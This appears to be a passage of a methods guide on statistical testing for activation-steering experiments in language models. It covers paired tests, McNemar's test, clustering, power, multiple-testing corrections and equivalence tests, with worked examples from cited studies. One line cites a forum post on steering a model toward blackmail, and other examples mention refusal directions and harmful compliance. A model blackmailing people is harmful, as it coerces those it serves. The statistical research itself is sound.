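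These tests can indicate shifts in opposite directions because they measure different things. Suppose a push raises the truthful answer's probability by 0.01 on 190 prompts and lowers it by 0.30 on the other 10, where the text breaks down. The sign test and the Wilcoxon test both give very strong evidence of an upward shift, yet the mean has fallen by 0.0055. If the claim is about the average, the test should be the paired t-test or the sign-flip test on the mean. An experimenter who chooses the test after seeing the results can pick whichever one supports the conclusion they want.

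An experimenter who steers in both directions can also test directly whether the shift reverses, by calculating its antisymmetric and symmetric parts for each prompt. The tests above apply to either part. They show only whether the shift differs from zero, not whether a random direction would produce the same shift.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

With a yes-or-no outcome, most prompts may not change at all. McNemar's exact test uses only the discordant pairs, the prompts whose outcome differs between the two conditions. If the push made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. When n prompts changed and m of them went in the less common direction, the p-value is

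p = 2 × (C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts from n, and p cannot exceed 1. This is the sign test applied to the prompts that changed. If all n changed in the same direction, it reduces to 2/2ⁿ.

Jalal-Kamali used this test on the clarifying-question axis in Llama 3.3 70B. A reply counted as "derailed" if it asked for clarification, or otherwise strayed from the task, when it should have carried out the request. At each dose, the model answered the same 50 test prompts, always choosing the most probable token.

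The published rates limit how many prompts could have moved each way. The table gives p-values for the two extremes, one where every change goes the same way and one where as many prompts as possible move in opposite directions.

| Dose | Derailed | Net change (prompts) | p if all moved one way | p with the most opposing moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0% | −20 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| −6 | 4% | −18 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 |
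| −3 | 16% | −12 | 0.0005 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 40% | | | |
| +3 | 50% | +5 | 0.0625 | 0.55 |
| +6 | 60% | +10 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| +12 | 86% | +23 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0002 |

The paper reports p-values only for the two strongest pushes. At −12 no reply derailed, so all 20 prompts that derailed at baseline must have stopped derailing, and none could have started. This gives a p-value of 2/2²⁰, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, which matches the reported value. At +12 the net rise of 23 could mean that 23 prompts started derailing and none stopped, or that 24 started and one stopped. The reported p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ equals 2/2²³, so 23 must have started and none stopped. If one had stopped, the p-value would have been 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

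At +3, the smallest possible p-value for a net change of five prompts is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, so this comparison could not have gone below 0.05. At +6, whether the p-value is below 0.05 depends on counts that the paper does not give.

Comparing +3 with −3 gives a clearer result. Derailed replies rise from 8 to 25, a net change of 17, and the p-value is between 0.00002 and 0.005, depending on which prompts changed. The antisymmetric part of the effect is therefore well established even at this small dose. But 12 of the 17 come from the negative push, so the comparison does not show that the positive push works by itself.

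A push of ±12 is about as long as the median activation at the steered layer, so the smallest p-values come from the pushes that disturb the model most. Jalal-Kamali reports that the text stayed fluent and on task at both extremes, which is evidence against general damage. Still, a result at this size may not hold at natural sizes. In another task, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* found that a vector much larger than normal changed the answers of two models, but had almost no effect when scaled to the size of the natural change.

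The test also applies to the experiment that removed the axis. In the first run, 14 prompts stopped derailing and 2 started (p = 0.004). In the second run, 18 stopped and none started (p = 7.6 × 10⁻⁶). When Jalal-Kamali removed a random direction instead, four replies changed category in the first run. The totals imply that three stopped derailing and one started (p = 0.63).

Replies can change by chance even when the model always chooses the most probable token. Without any steering, 2 of the 50 replies from the local copy of the model got a different label from the hosted model's replies. Small disturbances can tip a borderline reply either way. McNemar's test allows for this because it compares the number of changes in each direction, and chance changes tend to balance out.

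### What counts as one observation

All of these tests assume independent observations. In steering experiments, one prompt can yield many answers, an answer contains hundreds of tokens, and several prompts may be versions of the same question. Treating every answer, token or reworded prompt as a separate observation makes the standard error too small.

#### Repeated answers to a prompt

When outcomes come from sampled answers, the variance of the differences has two sources. Wang calls them data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question. Averaging K answers per question divides the variance from prediction noise by K but doesn't change the variance from data noise.

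The constructed experiment with 200 prompts used exact probabilities. Suppose the experimenter can only sample answers and mark each one truthful or not. If the average probability is about 0.5, the sampling variance of a single difference is about 0.32, while the variance of the true differences across prompts is 0.08² = 0.0064.

| Answers per prompt in each condition | Standard deviation of the differences | Paired t |
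|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.9 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.08 | 3.5 |

With 100 answers to each of the 200 prompts, each condition has 20,000 answers. Treating these as independent observations would give an unpaired t of 4.0, which is higher than even the exact probabilities support. The right procedure is to average the answers to each prompt within each condition, subtract one condition's average from the other's, and analyse the 200 differences.

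Wang measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 percentage points without pairing and 8 with it. Using both pairing and averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. These comparisons were between different models, on questions with right and wrong answers. A model should differ less from its steered version than from another model, at least at small doses, so averaging may help more.

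Miller advises against trying to remove prediction noise with less compute by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. Suppose the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. With one sampled answer per question, the total variance is 1/4, of which 1/12 is data noise. At temperature zero, every probability above 0.5 becomes 1 and every other one becomes 0. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data noise to 1/4, so the total variance stays the same, and averaging repeated answers to each question can no longer reduce it.

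#### Tokens

Tokens within an answer depend strongly on each other. If steering changes the first word to "Sorry", the next hundred tokens of the refusal are not independent pieces of evidence. A score computed at every token, such as the probability of a word related to the property being steered, should therefore be averaged over each answer before any statistical test.

#### Related prompts

Suppose the 200 prompts in the constructed example are really 40 questions with five wordings each. If wordings of the same question respond alike to the push, there are fewer than 200 independent differences. For m equally correlated wordings per question, the standard error grows by a factor of

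√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the differences for two wordings of the same question.

| ρ | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0057 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.0076 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.0098 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.0126 | 1.6 |

At ρ = 1, the extra wordings add nothing and the experiment has 40 observations. The experimenter doesn't need to know ρ, because a clustered standard error estimates the effect of the correlation from the data. Miller's version for paired differences is

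SE = (1/n) × √(Σ_c (Σ_i (d_ic − d̄))²)

where d_ic is the difference for prompt i in cluster c, and d̄ is the mean of all n differences. For each cluster, one adds up the deviations from the mean and squares the total. If the deviations in a cluster are unrelated, they tend to cancel. If they all go the same way, their total is large, and so is its square.

When every question has the same number of wordings, averaging the five differences for each question and running a paired t-test on the 40 averages gives nearly the same result. This is also safer when there are few clusters, because the formula then tends to underestimate the standard error.

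Correcting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. Miller found that it became 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which presents the same mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.10 times as large on another reading test. These factors are for a single model's score. They may be smaller in a paired comparison, where some of the shared difficulty cancels out, but steering can still have similar effects on a model's answers to questions about the same passage.

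The bootstrap needs the same adjustment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which uses several paraphrases of each question, resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. It also runs its analysis on two samples from the same model, where there is no true effect. An experimenter can do the same with two unsteered runs that use different seeds. If much more than 5% of such comparisons give p-values below 0.05, something in the analysis is wrong. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that handles pairing and repeated sampling.

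#### Matching the unit to the claim

Sometimes there is more than one reasonable unit. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) steered QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 100 held-out block-stacking puzzles. The puzzles replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up", and the researchers repeated the test with 14 sets of replacement words. Without steering, the model's accuracy varied from 5% to 47% depending on the words.

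The error bars reflect variation between sets of words, which suits a claim that steering would also help with new replacement words. A claim about new puzzles would also have to account for variation between puzzles, especially if the same 100 puzzles appeared with every set. Treating all 1,400 combinations of puzzle and word set as independent would not properly support either claim.

Every prompt in a steering experiment also shares the same axis, so a paired test with 200 prompts estimates how well that axis would work on new prompts, not how well one built from new examples would. Jalal-Kamali's second run addressed this by rebuilding the axis from the other half of the prompts. The two axes had a cosine similarity of 0.82, and removing either one reduced the number of derailed replies.

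### A slope across all the doses

With several doses, an experimenter can test whether the outcome rises steadily with the dose. This test uses all the doses together, whereas comparing each dose with the baseline uses only two points of the response curve at a time. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used a mixed-effects model to test for such a trend in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*.

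The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct moral dilemmas with two options, one of which breaks a rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. Adding context to a dilemma, for example by making the hostages members of "your family", tends to make the model more likely to choose the rule-breaking option. The outcome is how much this probability increases. The researchers built one axis for each of three kinds of context: good consequences, vivid suffering and close relationships. They then steered the model on 32 held-out dilemmas at 11 coefficients from −5 to +5. They averaged each outcome over three question formats, two answer orders and ten samples.

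This produced 352 outcomes per axis, but only 32 independent dilemmas. A dilemma in which context matters a lot at one dose probably also has a high outcome at the next. The mixed-effects model allows for this:

y_ik = β₀ + β₁α_k + b_i + e_ik

Here y_ik is the outcome for dilemma i at coefficient α_k, β₀ is the average outcome without steering, and β₁ is the average change in outcome per unit of α. The random intercept b_i raises or lowers the whole line for dilemma i, and e_ik is the remaining noise.

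| Context | β₀ | β₁ | 95% interval for β₁ | Predicted outcome at −5 | Predicted outcome at +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 0.089 | 0.022 | 0.018 to 0.026 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| Suffering | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.022 to 0.030 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| Relationships | 0.058 | 0.017 | 0.014 to 0.019 | −0.03 | 0.14 |

When the context is good consequences, for example, changing α by one unit changes the outcome by 2.2 percentage points, but going from −5 to +5 changes it by 22. The slope combines evidence from all 11 doses, so it can show a shift that would be unclear at any one of them.

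This model gives each dilemma its own intercept but assumes they all have the same slope. That assumption is doubtful, because Tan and colleagues found negative slopes for almost half the questions in some data sets. If slopes differ, the interval should also include the uncertainty from having tested these 32 dilemmas rather than others.

Sauter and Schirmer describe their method for calculating the intervals in two ways, and only one accounts for differences in slope between dilemmas. A scenario-level bootstrap accounts for them because it resamples whole dilemmas. A parametric bootstrap does not, because it simulates new data from the fitted model, which assumes a common slope. If they used the parametric bootstrap, with 32 dilemmas and 11 evenly spaced doses, differences in slope could make the published intervals up to about three times too narrow. Widening the interval for relationships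 by that factor would give roughly 0.009 to 0.025, and the other two intervals would also stay above zero. The results would therefore still support positive average slopes, though the estimates might be less precise than reported.

A simpler analysis that avoids the assumption is to fit a separate line to each dilemma and run a one-sample t-test on the 32 slopes. When every dilemma has an outcome at every dose, the average slope equals β₁, and the spread of the slopes includes any real differences between dilemmas. Plotting the slopes also shows how many dilemmas moved the wrong way. Like any test of a slope over symmetric doses, this tests only the antisymmetric part of the effect.

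### Consistent, large and important shifts

A small p-value is evidence that the average shift is not zero. The shift may still be small, or too irregular to predict what will happen on a given prompt. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, size and consistency changed in opposite directions between the lowest and highest doses:

| Dose | Pairs | Mean shift from control | d_z |
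|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 | −1.40 | −1.30 |
| High | 91 | −1.67 | −0.93 |
| Extreme | 77 | −2.24 | −1.10 |

The extreme dose moved the average score 60% further than the low dose, but the shift varied more across pairs relative to its size. Ranking the doses by d_z would therefore make the smallest shift look like the strongest effect. The comparison is also less certain because a fifth of the low-dose pairs were missing at the extreme dose.

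Even an almost perfectly consistent shift may reveal little about a model's behaviour. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) studied how models interpret words like "some", which people often take to mean "not all". Cho extracted a model's internal vector for a sentence such as "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun", then pushed it along the difference between the "all" and "not all" versions of the sentence, toward "not all". Cho then measured which of those two versions the pushed vector resembled more.

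Wilcoxon tests gave p-values below 0.001 in all four models. But a push along the difference between two vectors will bring almost any vector closer to the second one. The models also generated no text in this experiment, so the result does not show that the push would change their answers. People draw the "not all" kind of inference much more readily from some words than from others, but equal pushes erased the differences between words in the models. The correlation between the words' rankings before and after steering was close to zero in every model.

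Whether a small shift matters depends on what the outcome measures and how people will use the model. A rise of 0.02 in an average truthfulness score may be too small for any reader to notice. The same rise in the probability of complying with a harmful request would mean about 20,000 more harmful answers per million such requests.

An experimenter should therefore decide before the experiment what size of shift would matter, then compare the whole confidence interval with it. Suppose that in the constructed experiment with 200 prompts, a shift in truthfulness matters only if it reaches 0.05. The paired interval of 0.009 to 0.031 lies entirely above zero and below 0.05, so the shift is real but too small to matter. The unpaired interval of −0.04 to 0.08 includes both zero and 0.05, so it supports neither conclusion, and it would be a mistake to report that result as "no effect".

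## Choosing the sample size and allowing for many tests

An experiment with too few prompts often ends with a confidence interval that includes both zero and a shift large enough to matter. Experimenters can avoid this by calculating beforehand how many prompts they need. But more prompts do not make false positives less likely. Anyone who tests many layers, doses, axes and outcomes will get some small p-values by chance, so the significance threshold has to allow for the number of tests.

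### The number of prompts

Power is the probability that an experiment gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a stated size. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

Let δ be the smallest shift worth detecting and s the standard deviation of the paired differences. With n independent prompts, the mean difference has a standard error of s/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level is significant when the mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true shift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed mean would fall short half the time. For it to fall short only 20% of the time, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

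δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√n

Solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × s²/δ²

Halving the shift quadruples the number of prompts needed. In the constructed experiment on truthful answers, s was 0.08 and the shift was 0.02, so 126 prompts would have been enough.

Yes-or-no outcomes need many more. Each difference is then +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether the answer changed to "yes", changed to "no" or stayed the same. If ψ is the share of discordant pairs, the variance of the differences is ψ − δ², so

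n = 7.85 × (ψ − δ²)/δ²

Suppose 10% of pairs are discordant, with 6% of prompts changing to "yes" and 4% to "no". Detecting this 2-point shift requires 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0004)/0.0004, or about 1,950 prompts. McNemar's exact test requires about 5% more. The table gives the approximate number of prompts for other hypothetical cases.

| Discordant pairs | 2-point shift | 4-point shift | 6-point shift |
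|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 970 | 240 | Impossible |
| 10% | 1,950 | 480 | 210 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 970 | 430 |

With 200 prompts and 10% discordant pairs, an experiment has 80% power to detect a shift of about 6 points. If the true shift were 2 points, the result would be significant only about 15% of the time. The observed shift would have to be at least 4.4 points to be significant, so any significant estimate of the effect would be more than twice its true size.

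A pilot run gives only a rough estimate of the share of discordant pairs. If 5 of 50 pairs are discordant, the 95% interval for the share runs from 3% to 22%. Detecting a 2-point shift could then require between about 650 and 4,300 prompts, so it is safer to plan for a share near the top of that interval.

### Comparing the two signs directly

If a push of +k raises the outcome by 2 points and a push of −k lowers it by 2, the two conditions differ by 4 points. The share of discordant pairs may also double, from 10% to 20%, if the two pushes change the outcomes on different prompts. The formula then gives about 970 prompts, half as many as a comparison with the baseline requires. If the share stayed at 10%, 480 prompts would be enough.

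This comparison tests only the part of the effect that changes sign when the push reverses, so showing that both pushes work still requires comparing each one with the baseline.

### How a search produces false positives

When a push has no effect, a test at the 5% level still comes out significant 5% of the time. With m independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 40% for ten tests. Searching nine layers at eight nonzero doses takes 72 tests. If no push has an effect, an average of 3.6 tests will be significant, and the chance of at least one is over 97%. Testing three versions of the axis on four outcomes raises the number of tests to 864 and the expected number of false positives to 43.

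Neighbouring layers and doses give similar results, so these tests are not independent. This correlation doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it tends to make them occur in clusters. An effect that appears in three adjacent layers may therefore look confirmed when all three results come mostly from the same chance variation.

### Holm's procedure

Holm's procedure keeps the chance of even one false positive in a family of m tests at or below 5%:

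1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all those after it are not significant.

Papers often report adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. The adjustment multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the adjustment raises it to match.

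A drug trial with three doses and a placebo provides an example. *Closed MCP‐Mod for Pairwise Comparisons of Several Doses With a Control* gives the unadjusted p-values, to which Holm's procedure applies as follows:

| Dose | Unadjusted p | Threshold | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0065 | 0.0167 | 0.0195 |
| 0.4 | 0.0247 | 0.0250 | 0.0494 |
| 0.1 | 0.3492 | 0.0500 | 0.3492 |

Two doses are significant after correction. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by three, would raise the middle one to 0.074 and leave only one dose significant.

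Tests based on resampling need enough resamples to reach these thresholds. One of Jung and colleagues' secondary analyses had 1,300 tests, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.000038. They used 10,000 resamples, which cannot give a p-value below 0.0001, so, as they point out, no result could have passed. They would have needed at least 26,000 resamples.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

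With thousands of tests, ruling out even one false positive means missing many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest a threshold of 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
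4. Count that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

In a constructed example with five tests, the two procedures give different answers:

| k | p | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

Holm's procedure stops at the second p-value, so only one result counts as significant. Benjamini–Hochberg gives four significant results. The third is included even though its p-value is above its own threshold, because the fourth p-value passes. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad screen for effects to follow up, while Holm's procedure suits a short list of claims that each have to be right.

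### Story steering at 4σ and 8σ

Jung and colleagues used Holm's procedure when they steered OLMo's stories toward and away from social events. At each dose, they treated the two comparisons with unsteered stories as one family.

| Dose | Direction | Change in social share (points) | 95% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | Toward | +5.85 | 0.84 to 10.95 | 0.0549 |
| 4σ | Away | −5.62 | −10.47 to −0.68 | 0.0549 |
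| 8σ | Toward | +3.60 | −1.28 to 8.52 | 0.153 |
| 8σ | Away | −13.69 | −18.53 to −8.74 | below 0.001 |

At 4σ, both intervals exclude zero but neither adjusted p-value is below 0.05, because the p-values are adjusted for two tests and the intervals are not. The smaller unadjusted p-value, 0.0275, narrowly missed its threshold of 0.025. The procedure doubled it to 0.0549 and then raised the other p-value to match, which is why the two adjusted values are identical.

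The sample was too small for effects of this size. If the true shifts were as large as the estimates, 100 seeds would give each comparison only about a 60% chance of an unadjusted p-value below 0.05. Reaching 80% would take about 150 seeds.

Comparing the two pushes directly gives much stronger evidence. At 4σ, stories pushed toward social events had a social share 11.5 points higher than stories pushed away from them. If the errors in the three conditions are equal and equally correlated, this difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it is more than four standard errors from zero. The antisymmetric part of the effect is therefore well established at 4σ, even though neither push passed on its own.

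At 8σ, only the push away from social events passed when compared with unsteered stories. Both pushes passed when compared with the random direction, with changes of +6.65 and −10.64 points, because the random push lowered the share by about 3 points. Both comparisons are reasonable, but an experimenter who picks one after seeing the results has two chances to pass. Jung and colleagues treated the comparison with unsteered stories as the main one.

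### Whether a two-direction claim needs a correction

Jung and colleagues count a dose as working in both directions only if both adjusted p-values are below 0.05 and both shifts have the intended sign. This claim doesn't require a correction for testing two directions.

The claim that both pushes work is false if either one fails. If the push toward social events does nothing, the experimenter can make a false claim only when that comparison is significant by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time, however well the other push works. Testing both directions doesn't raise this error rate, because both comparisons must be significant to support the claim. The experimenter can therefore test each direction at the ordinary 5% level and use the larger of the two p-values as the p-value for the joint claim. This is called an intersection-union test.

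*The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* applies the same rule to drugs that must succeed on every outcome. The FDA, the US drug regulator, also lists this as a case where multiple outcomes do not inflate the false-positive rate. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) gives the general principle that a correction is necessary when any one significant result would be enough to support the claim. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* gives the example of a treatment that counts as effective if it improves either pain or physical function. A claim that an axis works "in at least one direction" is of this kind, so it needs Holm's procedure.

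For both directions to pass, Holm's procedure requires one p-value below 0.025 and the other below 0.05. At 4σ, the result failed the extra requirement of 0.025. The larger unadjusted p-value is between 0.0275 and 0.0549, and the intervals suggest that it is near the lower end. The intersection-union test would therefore probably accept the two-direction claim at 4σ.

But Jung and colleagues tried six doses, so if success at any dose would support the claim, it needs a correction across doses. The experimenter can take the larger of the two directions' p-values at each dose and apply Holm's procedure to the six results. The claims at 16σ and 32σ pass easily, but the p-value at 4σ, which ranks third, is multiplied by four and becomes at least 0.11. Alternatively, the experimenter can fix an order in advance, say from the strongest dose to the weakest, and test each at 5% until one fails. This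 accepts 32σ and 16σ and stops at 8σ, so it never reaches 4σ. Jung and colleagues corrected for the two directions but not for the six doses, and they call the comparison across doses descriptive. A claim that some dose works in both directions needs the opposite treatment.

#### The cost of requiring both

Requiring both the upward and downward tests to succeed lowers the power. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* gives the example of two independent outcomes, each with 80% power, where the chance that both succeed is only 64%. In steering, the chance is slightly lower because the two tests share a baseline. If the baseline happens to be too high, the upward shift looks smaller and the downward shift looks larger, which makes the tests less likely to succeed together.

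To compensate, an experiment needs about 30% more prompts, so the constructed yes-or-no case would need about 2,560 instead of 1,950. *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* reports a matching increase for a medical trial, from 64 participants per group for one outcome to 83 when two must both succeed. Even so, *A comparison of methods for designing hybrid type 2 cluster-randomized trials* (2025) found that the test requiring both outcomes to succeed had more power than a Bonferroni correction.

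#### Claims about several models

The same reasoning applies to an axis tested in several models. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) distinguishes claims that a method is better on every data set, on at least one, or on at least u of N. A simple p-value for the last kind is the u-th smallest p-value multiplied by N − u + 1. Suppose four models give p-values of 0.002, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20:

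| Claim | Calculation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Works in at least one model | 4 × 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Works in at least two | 3 × 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Works in at least three | 2 × 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Works in all four | 1 × 0.20 | 0.20 |

These results support a claim about two models but not about three, even though three of the four p-values are below 0.05.

### Testing 67 behaviours for side effects

Ong and colleagues faced the problem of many tests on a much larger scale. In an August 2026 study, they measured how steering one behaviour changes others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They listed 67 behaviours, such as empathy, humour and strictness in refusing, and built an axis for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. For each axis, they sampled four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five doses, which came to about 128,000 answers per model across all the axes. A judge scored every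 answer on all 67 behaviours.

They fitted a line relating the score to the dose for each prompt, then tested whether the average of the 96 slopes differed from zero. This avoids treating the 1,920 answers for an axis as independent observations. But the prompts came in six groups of 16, such as coding questions and emotional messages. If slopes within a group tend to be similar, the p-values are still too small.

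Testing each of 67 axes on the other 66 behaviours takes 67 × 66 = 4,422 tests. If there were no side effects, about 221 of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The main analysis included only axes that reliably changed their own behaviour, 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. This left 3,432 tests per Gemma model and 3,102 for Qwen, so about 172 and 155 would be significant by chance alone.

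| Model | Tests | Significant after Benjamini–Hochberg | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 3,432 | 1,124 | 33% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3,432 | 1,676 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,102 | 1,562 | 50% |

At a false discovery rate of 5%, about 56 of the 1,124 results for Gemma-3-4B would be false. When the researchers split the prompts in two, most side effects appeared in both halves. Among the 100 largest effects in each half, at least 99% had the same sign in the other half. Over the full range of doses, the median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale.

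Some pairs of traits affected each other in opposite directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Showing this requires both effects to be significant and to have opposite signs, so Ong and colleagues used the intersection-union test for each pair, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, 39 of 39 pairs passed, compared with 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen. These rates are inflated because the researchers had selected the pairs using the same data. Better evidence comes from selecting pairs on half the prompts and testing them on the other half, where 92% to 99% passed.

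#### Forecasting the side effects

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering. They used 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model to learn a linear map W from activations at the steered layer to activations a few layers later. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. Their forecast for steering along v is the dot product of Wv and r. Wv estimates how steering changes the activations at the later layer, and the dot product with r estimates how much that change affects the behaviour.

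They tested the forecasts on behaviours whose measured side effects were not used to fit the forecasts. Among the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects, the predicted direction was correct 68% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction was correct 50% to 58% of the time.

The forecast's advantage over a simpler method, the cosine similarity between two axes, is less certain. Cosine similarity predicted the direction correctly in 66% to 75% of the top tenth of its predictions, and the difference from the forecast was within the noise in every model. The forecast did rank side effects better, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 compared with 0.14 to 0.28, and it also works for behaviours that have no usable axis. Both methods' correlations are far below the 0.79 to 0.91 that the reliability of the measurements would allow. Behaviours'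 average responses to other axes were a better guide to which would change most, but measuring those responses requires steering first. The forecast can therefore help choose which side effects to test, but they still need to be tested.

### Freezing the layer and dose before a final test

Corrections for multiple tests work only if the experimenter counts every test, including abandoned ones. A simpler approach is to search freely on one set of prompts, choose a single setting, and test it once on new prompts. The final test then needs no correction for the search, because a setting that did well by chance on the first prompts has no advantage on the new ones.

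In the constructed yes-or-no case with 200 prompts and 10% discordant pairs, the standard error is 2.2 points. If none of 72 independent settings has any effect, the best will still appear to gain about 5 points on average by luck, but its average gain on new prompts will be zero.

Before the final test, the experimenter should write down the axis and its positive end, the layer, the doses, the outcome, the statistical test, the number of prompts and the rule for broken answers. If the chosen setting fails, picking another and testing it on the same prompts makes the final test part of the search. Raj ruled this out in advance. The settings that gained most on the questions used to choose them also tended to gain most on the test questions (rank correlation 0.945). Fixing these choices in advance does not remove the need for a correction if there are many final tests. A claim that one particular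 setting among Raj's 109 works should allow for the other 108.

### Showing that an effect is absent

A non-significant result may mean that the push did nothing or that the experiment was too small. The push toward social events at 8σ gave an interval of −1.28 to 8.52 points, which includes both zero and a shift larger than the one estimated at 4σ. Ong and colleagues set every non-significant side effect to zero, so some of those zeros may be real effects below their detection limit of about 0.10 points.

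Equivalence testing can show that an effect is too small to matter. The experimenter chooses a margin Δ before the experiment, then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to show that the shift is above −Δ and below +Δ. Both tests must succeed, so this is another intersection-union test and needs no correction for multiple testing. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

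Showing that a shift is absent takes about as many prompts as detecting one. If the true shift is zero, the number needed for 80% power is

n = 8.56 × ψ/Δ²

Showing equivalence within a margin of 2 points takes about 2,140 prompts if 10% of pairs are discordant. With only 200 prompts, the 90% interval would extend about 3.7 points either side of the estimate, so the experiment could never show equivalence within that margin.

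Ong and colleagues used an equivalence test to check the common safety rule that an axis with low cosine similarity to the refusal direction will not affect refusal. Across 46 to 51 axes per model, the correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal was between −0.22 and −0.11. The 95% intervals ruled out a positive correlation above 0.19, enough to show that the rule is unreliable. But they could not show that the correlation was within 0.2 of zero (p ≥ 0.28), so they did not claim that similarity and effect were unrelated.

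When only harm matters, a one-sided version called a non-inferiority test is enough. Raj's limit on side effects works this way, so a small sample makes a dose harder to approve. Testing for a significant loss instead would make harm easier to miss when the sample is small. For example, if steering changed whether the model was right on 20% of the 64 GSM8K problems in one of Raj's conditions, the interval would extend about 11 points either side of the estimate, so a loss of 10 points could easily go undetected.

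## What an established effect shows and where it carries over

Suppose an experiment has passed every test so far. Pushing toward "truthful" raises the truthfulness score, pushing the other way lowers it, and matched control directions do neither. The experimenter has shown that pushing along this axis changes the model's answers to prompts like the ones tested. Further conclusions each need separate evidence, such as that the model normally relies on the axis when it answers truthfully, or that the same dose will work equally well in another setting.

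### Four claims about an axis

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The axis can be read from activations | On new examples, projections separate positive from negative, even when the two are matched for wording and length |
| Pushing along it changes outputs | On new prompts, the outcome changes more than under matched control directions |
| The unsteered model uses it | With no push, removing the natural variation along the axis weakens the behaviour more than an equally large change elsewhere does |
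| It means what its label says | Results fit the label in cases where the likeliest rival meaning predicts something else |

An axis can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Jung and colleagues' probe predicted social events from Gemma's activations, but steering along the probe's axis never worked in both directions. The forum post *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a similar case in another Gemma model.

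A push along an axis can also change the output even if the unsteered model doesn't use that axis, because later layers may react to activations outside their natural range in ways that don't occur with ordinary text. To test whether the model uses the axis, the experimenter sets every projection onto it to the average instead of adding a push. When Jalal-Kamali removed the clarifying-question axis, for example, the model asked fewer clarifying questions. A removal that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network may do the same job and compensate.

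Even if a model uses an axis, the axis may be mislabeled. An axis labeled "truthful" might represent hedging instead. To distinguish the two, the experimenter needs questions whose true answers are blunt. Steering toward "truthful" should make the model's answers to those questions blunter if the axis represents truthfulness, but not if it represents hedging.

### Finding where a sign error arises

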